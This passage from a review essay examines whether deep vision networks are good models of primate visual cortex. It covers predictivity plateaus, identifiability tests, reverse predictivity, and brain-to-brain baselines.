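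The plateau varied widely across datasets. With a linear map and all the available images, the noise-corrected correlation was 0.80 for Papale and colleagues' large macaque dataset, 0.69 for the larger fMRI dataset and 0.25 for the noisier EEG dataset. So 0.48 is not a general limit on how well networks can predict visual cortex.

The biggest improvements came from fitting the map on more images. Each doubling of the number of images added a roughly constant amount to the score. When Gokce and colleagues extrapolated these curves, four of the human datasets approached a perfect 1.0, the macaque dataset about 0.9 and the larger fMRI dataset about 0.8. An extrapolated 1.0 is weak evidence, but the upward trend indicates that part of the gap between a network's score and the noise ceiling exists because experimenters had too few images to fit the map well.

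Training a small vision transformer partly on neural recordings raised its average score from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its recognition accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. Replacing the linear map with a small attention module, shared between the two monkeys, raised the macaque score from 0.801 to 0.846. This second change had a much larger effect without altering the network, although the two scores are averages over different sets of recordings.

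The 2026 results therefore support the plateau, since more of the usual training soon stops improving the score under a fixed map. But a score of 0.48 doesn't mean that networks lack half of what the neurons encode, because a better-fitted map can recover some of the rest from the same network.

### Studies in which the match gets worse

Linsley and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, report that the match to cortex declines rather than levels off as networks become more accurate. They first saw this decline in 104 networks on three macaque IT datasets from Brain-Score, then tested 135 networks on recordings that show which part of an image drives a neuron.

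The recordings came from face-selective patches of IT in two macaques. The experimenters showed each monkey 14 images, shifting each image to many positions (256 for one monkey and 49 for the other) so that different parts of it fell within the neurons' receptive fields. This gave a map of each neuron's response across each image. The experimenters fitted the networks to these maps and tested them on held-out images. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict the maps less well. Self-supervised training, adversarial training and larger training sets did not help.

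The maps also suggest how the models' responses differ from the neurons'. The neurons responded to faces, to some other objects and to parts of the scene where a face would be expected. The best-fitting units in ResNetv2-152x4, one of the most accurate networks, responded strongly to the background.

To test whether training caused the mismatch, Linsley and colleagues retrained six networks with an added penalty, which they call the neural harmonizer. For each image, they calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the network's output. The penalty grew when this pattern differed from a map of the regions that people find useful for recognizing the object. The human maps came from an online game and covered about 200,000 images. The six retrained networks predicted all three sets of recordings significantly better than the best ordinary network did. Because the penalty changes the training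 but not the design, much of the mismatch must come from training.

The decline has fairly broad support, since it also appeared in the three Brain-Score datasets. The explanation for it rests on narrower evidence, because the finding about backgrounds and the test of the harmonizer come from 28 photographs and recordings of 95 neurons, all in patches chosen for their response to faces. The thousands of image positions don't make up for the small sample, since they are all views of the same few scenes.

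Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They find the weighted sum of neural responses that best separates two categories of image, such as boats and planes. This sum gives each image a score for how boat-like or plane-like it is to that brain. They score the images the same way for a network, then correlate the two sets of scores separately among the boats and among the planes. The correlation therefore depends on whether the same boats score as most plane-like in both systems, not just on whether both can tell boats from planes.

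Qian and colleagues used V4 and IT recordings from two macaques and 3,200 images. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, while the average correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.29. More accurate networks agreed with the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and agreement. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.27 for nine adversarially trained networks and 0.24 for 13 networks trained on larger datasets.

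This study may exaggerate the decline because Qian and colleagues always used the last layer before the output, while most studies search for the layer that matches best. Training shapes the layer before the output most directly for ImageNet's categories, so an accurate network could have an earlier layer that resembles IT and still score poorly here.

In a third study, *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)*, Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025) compared networks with fMRI responses from ten people who viewed 72 inanimate objects on white backgrounds. They left out animals because the difference between animate and inanimate things dominates responses in this part of the brain, so a network can score well by capturing that difference alone. They tested AlexNet against the networks that led Brain-Score in April 2025, overall and for V1, V4 and IT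 separately, and against DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. None of these networks beat AlexNet in any of three regions of visual cortex, and most did significantly worse. In the most anterior region, all of them left a substantial part of the reliable response unexplained.

### Evidence that scale still helps

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, make the best case for continued improvement. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, varying model size, amount of training and image type separately. When they compared the models with human fMRI and MEG responses, they found that all three factors affected the match.

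For size, they report these correlations between predicted and measured fMRI responses, averaged over voxels:

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The increases are statistically reliable, but they shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, even though each step multiplies the parameters by about four. That looks more like the approach to a plateau than an exception to it. Larger versions mainly improved predictions for higher areas, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex, and in V1 and V2 only the smallest versions gained. The macaque benchmarks stop at IT, so they could not have detected an improvement in prefrontal cortex.

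The amount of training had a bigger effect. The average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after, and the network reached half its final score after about 2 percent of the training. Scores for regions far from V1 took longer to reach their halfway points than scores for regions near it.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the Large version, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells, using 10 million images for each. All three copies became better at predicting brain activity, and the one trained on ordinary photographs did best in every region, including V1. They could not tell whether its advantage came from the colors and textures of everyday scenes or from their content. The people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, which may have favored that copy.

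In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with human fMRI data, using sets of networks that differed in one respect at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well, while differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect. The variety of training images seems to matter more than their number. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, networks trained on ImageNet's objects did much better than networks trained only on places or faces, but moving to a much larger version of ImageNet brought no significant gain.

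### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Recordings | Comparison | As networks grow or improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gokce and Schrimpf | macaque V1, V2, V4, IT | fitted linear map | match rises, then levels off |
| Gokce and colleagues | macaque electrodes; human fMRI, EEG, MEG | fitted linear map | match rises, then levels off |
| Linsley and colleagues | macaque IT | fitted linear map | match falls |
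| Qian and colleagues | macaque V4 and IT | agreement on category decisions | match falls |
| Torres Diaz and Alvarez | human fMRI | RSA without reweighting | none better than AlexNet |
| Raugel and colleagues | human fMRI and MEG | fitted linear map | match rises in shrinking steps |

Whether the recordings come from macaques or humans explains little of this. Gokce and colleagues found the same leveling off in both species, and at least one study in each found that newer networks matched the cortex no better than older ones, or matched it worse.

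Qian and colleagues found a decline where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. The difference in measures explains more of this disagreement than the recordings do, since Qian and colleagues appear to have used the same public macaque recordings that supply Brain-Score's V4 and IT benchmarks. A network keeps its score under a fitted map as long as the useful information is still somewhere in the layer. The decision measure depends only on how the network separates categories, which can become less like how monkeys do it even while that information remains, so both results can be right.

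Differences in reweighting probably also help explain AlexNet's good showing. *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2021) found that reweighting substantially improves predictions of human responses. Torres Diaz and Alvarez did not allow it, which they name as one possible reason their ranking differs from Brain-Score's. The choice of images is another possible reason. In the 2024 study with 224 networks, which Alvarez co-wrote, AlexNet had no such advantage on photographs that included animals and people.

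Whether layers line up with brain areas in the right order also depends on the network. Using human fMRI data, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* that this ordering improved with size in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, but worsened with size in DINOv2 and several others. Raugel and colleagues found that it improved with size in DINOv3, though noisily.

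The difference between the results of Linsley and colleagues and those of the two scaling studies is harder to explain, because all three used fitted linear maps and the decline also appeared on Brain-Score's own data. The scaling results may mostly reflect the amount of training under standard recipes, whereas Linsley and colleagues sorted public networks by accuracy. The methods engineers use to gain the last few points of accuracy may harm the match. The harmonizer's success is consistent with this explanation, but nobody in these studies tested it directly.

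### When the animal has a task

In most of these experiments the animals or people just looked at pictures. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from IT in two macaques both when the monkeys viewed 1,320 images passively and when they had to tell objects apart using the same images.

The 38 networks predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex slightly worse during the task, although the researchers had expected them to do better because the networks are trained to recognize objects. The drop was much larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for responses at 70 to 100 milliseconds. By the later window, signals have had time to travel back and forth between areas, which most of these networks cannot imitate.

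The responses during the task were also better than the passive ones at predicting which images the monkeys found hard. Fide and colleagues then learned a transformation from passive to active IT responses and applied it to the networks' activations. This improved the networks' predictions of the monkeys' behavior, which suggests that the networks lack something the task adds to IT. The overall difference between the conditions was modest, and the researchers still consider passive recordings useful for comparing models. But a network that captures what the task adds gets little credit for it on a benchmark that uses only passive viewing.

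### What a high rank is worth

When scores level off, networks with different designs and training methods score about the same. Gokce and colleagues suggest that large-scale training pushes them toward a common representation. If so, a high rank would at least identify a family of networks with similar internals. Conwell and colleagues, however, found that their top networks predicted the human brain about equally well despite clear differences in their representations, so they suspect that the usual methods of linking networks to brains are too flexible.

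The decision measure offers some evidence that the 43 ImageNet networks had not settled on one solution. Agreement was much higher within a design family than between families, and the networks as a whole agreed with one another about as much as the two monkeys did. Most of these networks are smaller than the largest ones on the scaling curves, so larger networks may still converge, but similar scores cannot establish that they do.

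Small differences in score among the leading networks are also uninformative, because many of them are statistically tied. With the same weights, AlexNet can score below the leading networks on one benchmark and match or beat them on another.

A very low rank is more useful than a high one because it can rule a network out as a model of the ventral stream. Networks trained on handwritten digits, for example, score poorly because their layers lack much of the information that a linear map needs to predict neurons there. Near the plateau, differences in rank don't help researchers choose between accounts of a network's internals. A researcher who finds a curve detector in the top-ranked network has hardly any more reason to expect one in V4 than if it had turned up in the tenth.

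## Whether a comparison would recognize the right model

In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung scored 15 convolutional networks and transformers on Brain-Score, and the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016 for macaque IT and 0.023 for macaque V4. Either these designs are equally good models of the cortex, or the score can't distinguish good models from bad ones.

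The second possibility is a problem of identifiability. A comparison has high identifiability if it would single out the correct model when that model is among the candidates. This differs from accuracy. A quartz watch and a mechanical watch can show the same time all day, so each predicts the other perfectly, but comparing their readings does not show which one has a battery.

Brain recordings can't show whether a comparison would identify the right model, because nobody knows which model of the cortex is correct. Researchers can find out by running the comparison on a system they already understand.

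### A known network in the brain's place

Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether the usual scores picked out its architecture. They used six networks:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional
- CORnet-S, which is recurrent and passes signals through the same layers several times
- ViT-B/32, a vision transformer
- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which combines information across image patches without attention

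Each network served as the target in turn. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer to stand in for recorded neurons, then used all six networks to predict the units' responses to 3,200 images of rendered objects. The images came from the experiment that produced Brain-Score's V4 and IT data. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training images as the target but had started from different random weights, except for the Mixer, where the candidate and target had identical weights.

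This test is much easier than comparing models with real cortex. The candidates include the right architecture, and the activations contain no noise. The test also samples its target more fully, since the researchers estimate that a typical set of recordings covers the cortex about as well as 1 to 200 units would cover a network layer.

With linear regression, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong one still won for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, the winner was CORnet-S, so a researcher who trusted that result would wrongly conclude that the target has recurrent connections. For other layers, the correct architecture's lead was too small to be statistically reliable.

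AlexNet also predicted macaque recordings as well as, or slightly better than, it predicted another copy of AlexNet. With this method, then, even a model with the right architecture scores about as high as networks already score on brain recordings, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

CKA, which needs no fitted map, did better. It ranked the correct architecture first for the targets tested, although some wrong networks scored nearly as high. When the researchers used every unit in the target layer instead of 3,000, the correct network scored much higher than the others.

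To measure how clearly a score favors the right model, they defined an identifiability index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the correct model's score and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. If the right model scores 0.80 and the others average 0.70, the index is $0.10/1.50 \approx 0.067$. An index of zero means the right model does no better than the average wrong one. But a positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification. Three wrong models scoring 0.82, 0.70 and 0.58 also average 0.70, and the first would beat the right model.

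The index depended heavily on the images. It was higher for rendered objects, ImageNet photographs and pictures collected from the web than for textures and noise like those in Brain-Score's V1 and V2 tests. This was true even for early layers. The difference may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets.

Neuroscientists often want to know which general type of architecture the brain has, for example whether the cortex does something like convolution or something like attention. They rarely expect its exact architecture to be among the models they compare. Han and colleagues therefore left out the target's own architecture when they compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of three further targets. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two types did not differ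 reliably.

| Target | Type | Undecided layers, regression | Undecided layers, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | convolutional | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | convolutional | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 1 | 7 |

Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks of different types overlapped in almost every layer. A researcher who tested only one or two networks of each type could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

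### Adding realistic noise

Noise in real data makes it harder to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test on human behavior. They used 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. They fitted 20 vision networks to these judgments, then used each network to generate artificial judgments that were as variable as the human ones. Finally, they compared how well all 20 networks predicted each artificial dataset.

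With 100,000 artificial judgments, the comparison picked the correct network, the one that had generated the data, less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it was still right less than 80 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The errors were systematic, because the comparison repeatedly picked one version of CLIP for data that other networks had produced. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

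These percentages do not transfer to neural recordings, which contain many continuous responses per image instead of a single choice, but the pattern probably applies more widely. When Avitan and Golan allowed a more flexible map between network and judgments, the networks predicted human choices better and became harder to tell apart. Under the most flexible map, several came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

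### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists also study neurons one at a time and damage parts of the brain to see what changes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari game console. Engineers know what every part of it does. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games, treating each game as a behavior.

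First they disabled the transistors one by one. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Another 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call the ones that only Donkey Kong needed "Donkey Kong transistors".

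They then measured tuning, as physiologists do for neurons, by plotting how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, clean tuning curves. The chip's design shows that the examples they examined are not directly involved in setting brightness, so the curves give the wrong idea of those transistors' function even though they describe their activity accurately.

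An analysis of all the transistors together did find the chip's clock signal and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, that learning constantly changes their connections, and that they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment.

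A stronger objection is that they left out some of the best methods. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that they never stimulated small groups of elements directly. Doing so could reveal the chip's logic gates, then the adders built from those gates, and so on. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested a different improvement on a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. When they removed one unit at a time, one unit seemed unimportant, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When they instead averaged over many combinations of removed units, that unit ranked as the most important in the network.

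The microprocessor study shows that several standard methods can give clear results and still mislead. This weakens premise 4, because much of what neuroscientists know about visual cortex comes from tuning curves and lesions, and they have no circuit diagram of the cortex to check their conclusions against. The study does not prove that neuroscience can't work out how a complex system operates.

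### Equal scores with different internal codes

The networks discussed so far learned to recognize images, and researchers compared them with neurons afterward. A digital twin learns from the neurons' responses, which might lead twins with equal scores to have similar internals. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, using recordings from V1 in three freely moving mice. They trained eight kinds of twin to predict the neurons' responses to video of what the mice saw. The twins differed only in the part that processes each video frame.

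The researchers then froze the twins and tried to read simple visual properties from their internal activations with a weighted sum. One test was to sort striped patterns into eight orientations, where guessing would give 0.125. Another was to detect a faint target, scored by average accuracy over a range of contrasts. Three of the twins illustrate the result:

| Frame-processing part | Prediction of mouse V1 | Orientation | Contrast |
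|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 |

The first two twins predict the neurons almost equally well and do equally well on contrast, but orientation is much easier to read from the first. The gap of 0.16 is larger than the variation between training runs. The third twin predicts the neurons less well than SqueezeNet but matches it on orientation. SqueezeNet may still contain the missing orientation information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If so, the two twins encode orientation differently.

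The prediction score was still informative. Across the eight kinds of twin, better prediction went with better orientation readout (correlation 0.79), so the score is useful for choosing between a good twin and a poor one. But a researcher would draw different conclusions about how mouse V1 encodes orientation from two twins that the score cannot distinguish.

Human data show something similar. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) pairs each trained network with an untrained network of the same architecture that predicted responses in human visual cortex almost equally well. It breaks a person's brain responses into dimensions and measures how well each network recovers them. In 21 of 29 pairs, the trained network recovered them better, by a margin larger than most differences between human brains with similar scores.

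### What this means for premise 3

Simple examples show that a network can share the cortex's features, and even match its responses perfectly, without building those features by the same steps or using them in the same way. This contradicts premise 3, under which shared features imply both.

A recurrent layer that runs three times, with its output fed back in between runs, ends with exactly the same activations for every image as a feedforward network of three layers that all have that layer's weights. No comparison of their final responses could show which one has the loop, however many images or neurons it included.

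For the second part, consider a network with two linear layers:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$$

In a two-layer linear network with output $\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$, the hidden activations are $\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$. Changing only $\mathbf{W}_2$ gives the network different outputs, but its hidden layer still matches the original perfectly on every similarity measure. Conversely, replacing $\mathbf{W}_1$ with $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ with $\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{A}^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but keeps the output the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze linear networks of this kind and conclude that strong linear predictivity need not mean that two networks perform the same function.

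Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs in different ways. Huang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to store three binary values, and it represented each of the eight possible combinations as a fixed pattern of activity. They then gradually changed its weights while preserving its outputs, until its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions instead of settling.

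Different algorithms can produce the same responses, so a high score cannot support premise 3 by itself. Evidence for that premise has to come from elsewhere, such as the wiring of the cortex, the timing of its responses, or experiments that disturb neurons. For example, the evidence that the ventral stream has feedback connections would be just as strong if a purely feedforward network had the highest score.

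### Making comparisons more discriminating

Identifiability depends on the particular comparison, so researchers can improve it. Han and colleagues recommend more natural images and recordings from more neurons. They also suggest images designed to separate specific architectures. For instance, testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing would help distinguish networks with local connections from networks in which everything connects to everything. Other researchers have built images on which particular models disagree.

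How well a comparison distinguishes models also depends on the measure. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision networks with one another and checked how well each measure separated families of similar design and training. They scored each measure by taking the difference between average similarity within families and between families, then dividing it by the typical spread of the similarity values. RSA scored 3.95 and linear prediction 2.02. This test assumes that different families should look different. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern and raises the possibility that the information a linear map can extract is more alike across families. If so, linear prediction separates families poorly partly because it measures something they share.

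Stricter measures do not always identify models better. In Han and colleagues' test of convolution against attention, CKA left more layers undecided than regression did, although it had been better at finding the exact architecture. Strict measures can also penalize a good model for harmless differences, which is an argument for using comparisons between animals to decide how strict a measure should be.

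Avitan and Golan recommend testing a comparison in simulation before relying on it. For a macaque experiment, researchers would generate artificial recordings from each candidate network, using the images, number of neurons and noise expected in the real experiment, then check how often the analysis identifies the network that produced them. If it often fails, the real experiment can't settle which candidate is right. Even if it succeeds, the winner in the real experiment may only be the closest of several wrong models, because none of the candidates is the cortex itself.

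## Two-way prediction and brain-to-brain comparison

A map fitted to predict cortical activity from a network layer can give little or no weight to any unit that doesn't improve the prediction. Neural predictivity therefore measures how much of the neurons' activity the layer can account for, but not how much of the layer has no counterpart in the neurons. Premise 2 is that the network and the cortex respond to the same properties, so it depends on both.

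Suppose a layer has 100 units. Forty of them carry exactly the same signals as the recorded neurons, and the other 60 respond to things unrelated to those neurons. A linear map from units to neurons gives the 60 unrelated units a weight of zero and predicts every neuron perfectly. A linear map from neurons to units predicts the 40 shared units perfectly and the other 60 not at all, so its average score is 0.40. Adding 900 more unrelated units to the layer would leave the first score perfect but lower the second to 0.04.

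Researchers compute the second score, reverse predictivity, much like the forward score, with ridge regression and held-out images, but they average over units instead of recording sites. Reverse predictivity can't replace the forward score. If all 100 units were copies of one signal that accounts for a tenth of the neurons' activity, the reverse score would be perfect and the forward score would be 0.1.

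### Predicting network units from macaque IT

Muzellec and Kar ran this test on macaque IT in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), and Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 natural or natural-looking images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, cars and chairs, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and artistic variations. Their conference report, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques while the animals made two-way choices covering all 45 possible pairs of the ten objects.

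Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT responses could not predict. Prediction between the two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry between networks and IT reflects a real mismatch in what they represent.

The monkey-to-monkey result supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. Researchers can record every unit in a model layer, but their electrodes reach only a few hundred of the many neurons in IT. In the example above, IT as a whole might contain neurons matching 70 of the 100 units, but if the electrodes reached only neurons matching 40, the reverse score would still be 0.40. Two monkeys with electrodes in similar places would also predict each other equally well, because both samples would miss the same neurons. A low reverse score therefore shows that the recorded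 neurons lack some of what the units carry, but IT as a whole may lack less. Recording from more sites would show how much of the gap comes from sampling.

The link to behavior is stronger evidence that the distinction matters. Muzellec and Kar ranked each network's units by how well IT predicted them, then compared how well the top and bottom tenths predicted which images monkeys and 80 human participants found hard. The top tenth predicted both species' performance better. Similarly, among the monkeys' own IT sites, those that the other monkey's IT predicted best were also better at predicting human behavior.

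One explanation is that networks and brains share the features that recognition depends on. Another is that a few hundred recording sites mostly pick up the strongest and most widespread signals in IT, such as the difference between animals and vehicles, which would help predict behavior in any system. Either way, the ranking is useful. Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the rest "unique". A researcher with an account of a common unit can look for its counterpart in macaque IT, but the recordings contain nothing against which to check an account of a unique unit.

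In York University's release, Kar concludes that AI systems solve visual tasks partly with "internal strategies that the brain may not use". Reverse predictivity alone can't establish this, because a network may contain unique units that have little effect on its output. To find out whether the network relies on those units, researchers would have to remove them and see whether its answers change.

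The forward and reverse scores can also move in opposite directions. Dodaro (2026), reporting on a talk by Muzellec in *CIAN Seminars*, writes that larger capacity and training for a single task raised the forward score and lowered the reverse score, while training on several behaviorally meaningful tasks improved prediction in both directions. If the effect of capacity holds generally, the share of units with no counterpart in the recordings could be growing in large networks even though their forward scores are flat. Viewing conditions can also affect one score without the other. In the recordings of Fide and colleagues, giving the macaques a task lowered the forward score but made no reliable overall difference to the reverse score.

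### Training a network toward a higher reverse score

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a change in training could reduce the asymmetry. They worked with the spectrum of a layer, which is the list of variances along its principal components, from largest to smallest. In many networks the variance of the $i$-th component falls off roughly as a power of its rank:

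$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tenth component has about 32 percent of the variance of the first. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it has about 3 percent, so the first few components account for most of the variance.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 without labels, using a method called SimCLR that teaches a network to recognize two altered copies of a photograph as the same picture. In some runs they added a penalty that grew as one layer's $\alpha$ moved away from a chosen target. They then compared that layer with 168 macaque IT sites and 3,200 images, and combined the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ using an index that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

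$$\text{combined} = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The combined score is high only if both scores are high. It is 0.57 for the layer with 40 shared units and 0.18 for the layer with 100 copies of one signal.

IT explained 12 percent of the variance of the average unit without the penalty, and 29 percent with the strongest penalty and the highest values of $\alpha$. The combined score rose from about 20 to 31 percent. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but it seems sizable when calculated from their formula. The reverse and combined scores imply that the forward score fell from somewhere above 40 percent to about 33 percent.

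The improvement may not mean that the network learned more of what IT encodes. The researchers confirmed that a higher $\alpha$ goes with lower effective dimensionality. When a few signals dominate a layer, most units are mixtures of those signals, so neurons that predict the signals will also predict most of the units. This favors low-dimensional layers, whereas the forward score favors high-dimensional ones.

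Some of the gain probably involved content shared with IT. Among the fifth of units that IT predicted best, the reverse score reached 45 percent, and at intermediate values of $\alpha$ the scores in the two directions were about equal. Combined scores kept improving beyond $\alpha = 1$, the value earlier work had found in mouse visual cortex, so copying the mouse value did not give the best match. The results come from one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings.

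### Another brain as the standard

The monkey-to-monkey comparison can also help researchers judge how high a model should score. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect copy of the recorded animal would get, but no model of the species can copy every individual, since individuals differ. The brain-to-brain baseline is the score another animal's brain gets when it takes the model's place.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes this baseline as the general standard. Researchers choose a measure and use it to compare every pair of animals, then to compare the model with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test can't tell the two sets of scores apart and the model's distances from the animals are not systematically larger than the animals' distances from one another. A model of a whole organism must also match behavior.

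How good a score looks can depend on the baseline. Suppose that, after correction for noise, a second monkey's IT predicts a site with a correlation of 0.70 and a network predicts it with 0.63. The network has reached 90 percent of the brain-to-brain baseline but explains only about 40 percent of the explainable variance. The paper puts current models at about 90 percent of the baseline on a widely used macaque IT dataset, and at similar levels on some human fMRI and mouse recordings. It therefore recommends collecting harder datasets instead of pursuing small gains on the existing ones. In macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, outside the visual areas, the best models are far below the baseline.

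The baseline could also help settle whether Malhotra and Bowers' background swaps count against the networks. The researchers behind the proposal think they don't, because IT itself encodes properties other than object category. Changing the background for a second monkey would test this directly. If that monkey's IT lost as much predictive accuracy as the networks did, the loss would not count against the networks.

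The proposal describes several limits. With too few neurons, images or repeats, the brain-to-brain score comes out too low, and many models will reach or beat it. The proposal suggests measuring how the baseline grows as researchers add data. A model can also beat the baseline by resembling an average brain, without the individual quirks that make one person's responses a worse guide to another's. The set of models is always finite, so a pass means only that the data have not ruled the model out.

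Macaque studies also have the problem of using few animals. Many use two monkeys, which gives at most two scores between animals and two between the model and the animals. With two values in each group, a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below one third, so it cannot detect a difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, however badly the model does. The result then depends entirely on whether the model's distances look systematically larger, and two animals are a poor basis for judging that.

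### The maps that connect one animal to another

The baseline still depends on how flexible a map researchers allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* limits the map to the inter-animal transform class, which it defines as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals of one population as accurately as possible. A stricter set is a proper subset of a less strict one, as one-to-one matching of units is of all weighted sums. Researchers then use the same class to compare a model with a brain in both directions, as they would compare two brains.

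To see what this class might look like, the researchers trained several copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights and treated them as a population of animals. Each unit applied softplus, a smooth version of the usual threshold rule, followed by random noise. A linear map related the same layer in two copies very well before the softplus step, but noticeably worse after it. The copies were again close to linearly related at the weighted sums of the next layer. The researchers call this pattern zippering.

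A threshold can break a linear relationship. For example, network A has two units with inputs $u$ and $v$, and one unit in network B has the input $u+v$, an exact weighted sum of A's inputs. Each unit then outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| $u$, $v$ | Outputs of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

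The only weighted sum plus a constant that fits the first three rows is twice A's first output, plus twice its second, minus 2, but in the fourth row it gives −2 instead of 0. A linear map between the networks' outputs therefore fails, even though both networks add up the same inputs.

Softplus never reaches zero, so researchers can undo it. Their improved map undoes softplus in one network, applies a linear map, and then applies softplus again to predict the other network's responses. It predicted the same layer in another copy of the network almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, despite being much less flexible. Real neurons' firing rates are the output of a similar thresholding step, but nobody knows its exact form, so the researchers used an approximate version of the map for brain data.

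They also measured specificity, which is how well a map tells brain areas or layers apart. Let $a$ be the average dissimilarity between the same area in different animals, and $b$ the average dissimilarity between different areas. Then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Some made-up values show why the strictest map need not be the most specific:

| Map | $a$ | $b$ | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
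| Very strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Intermediate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Very flexible | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The strict map keeps different areas apart but fails to match the same area across two animals. The flexible map does match it, but makes different areas look alike.

The real results followed this pattern. In recordings from 31 mice, the approximate softplus map predicted the same area in other mice better than linear regression did, and the map that matches individual neurons was worst at both prediction and specificity. In human fMRI data, ordinary ridge regression was best at both, and the softplus step had no clear benefit, perhaps because each voxel combines the activity of so many cells. The researchers conclude that accurate prediction and specificity need not trade off.

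This conclusion is well supported for telling areas apart, but telling mechanisms apart is harder. A map that separates V1 from V4 might not separate a convolutional network from a transformer. The researchers also note that random starting weights may not produce the kind of variation found among real brains, that they tried only a few classes of map, and that limited samples of neurons may affect prediction from brain to model. They used no macaque recordings.

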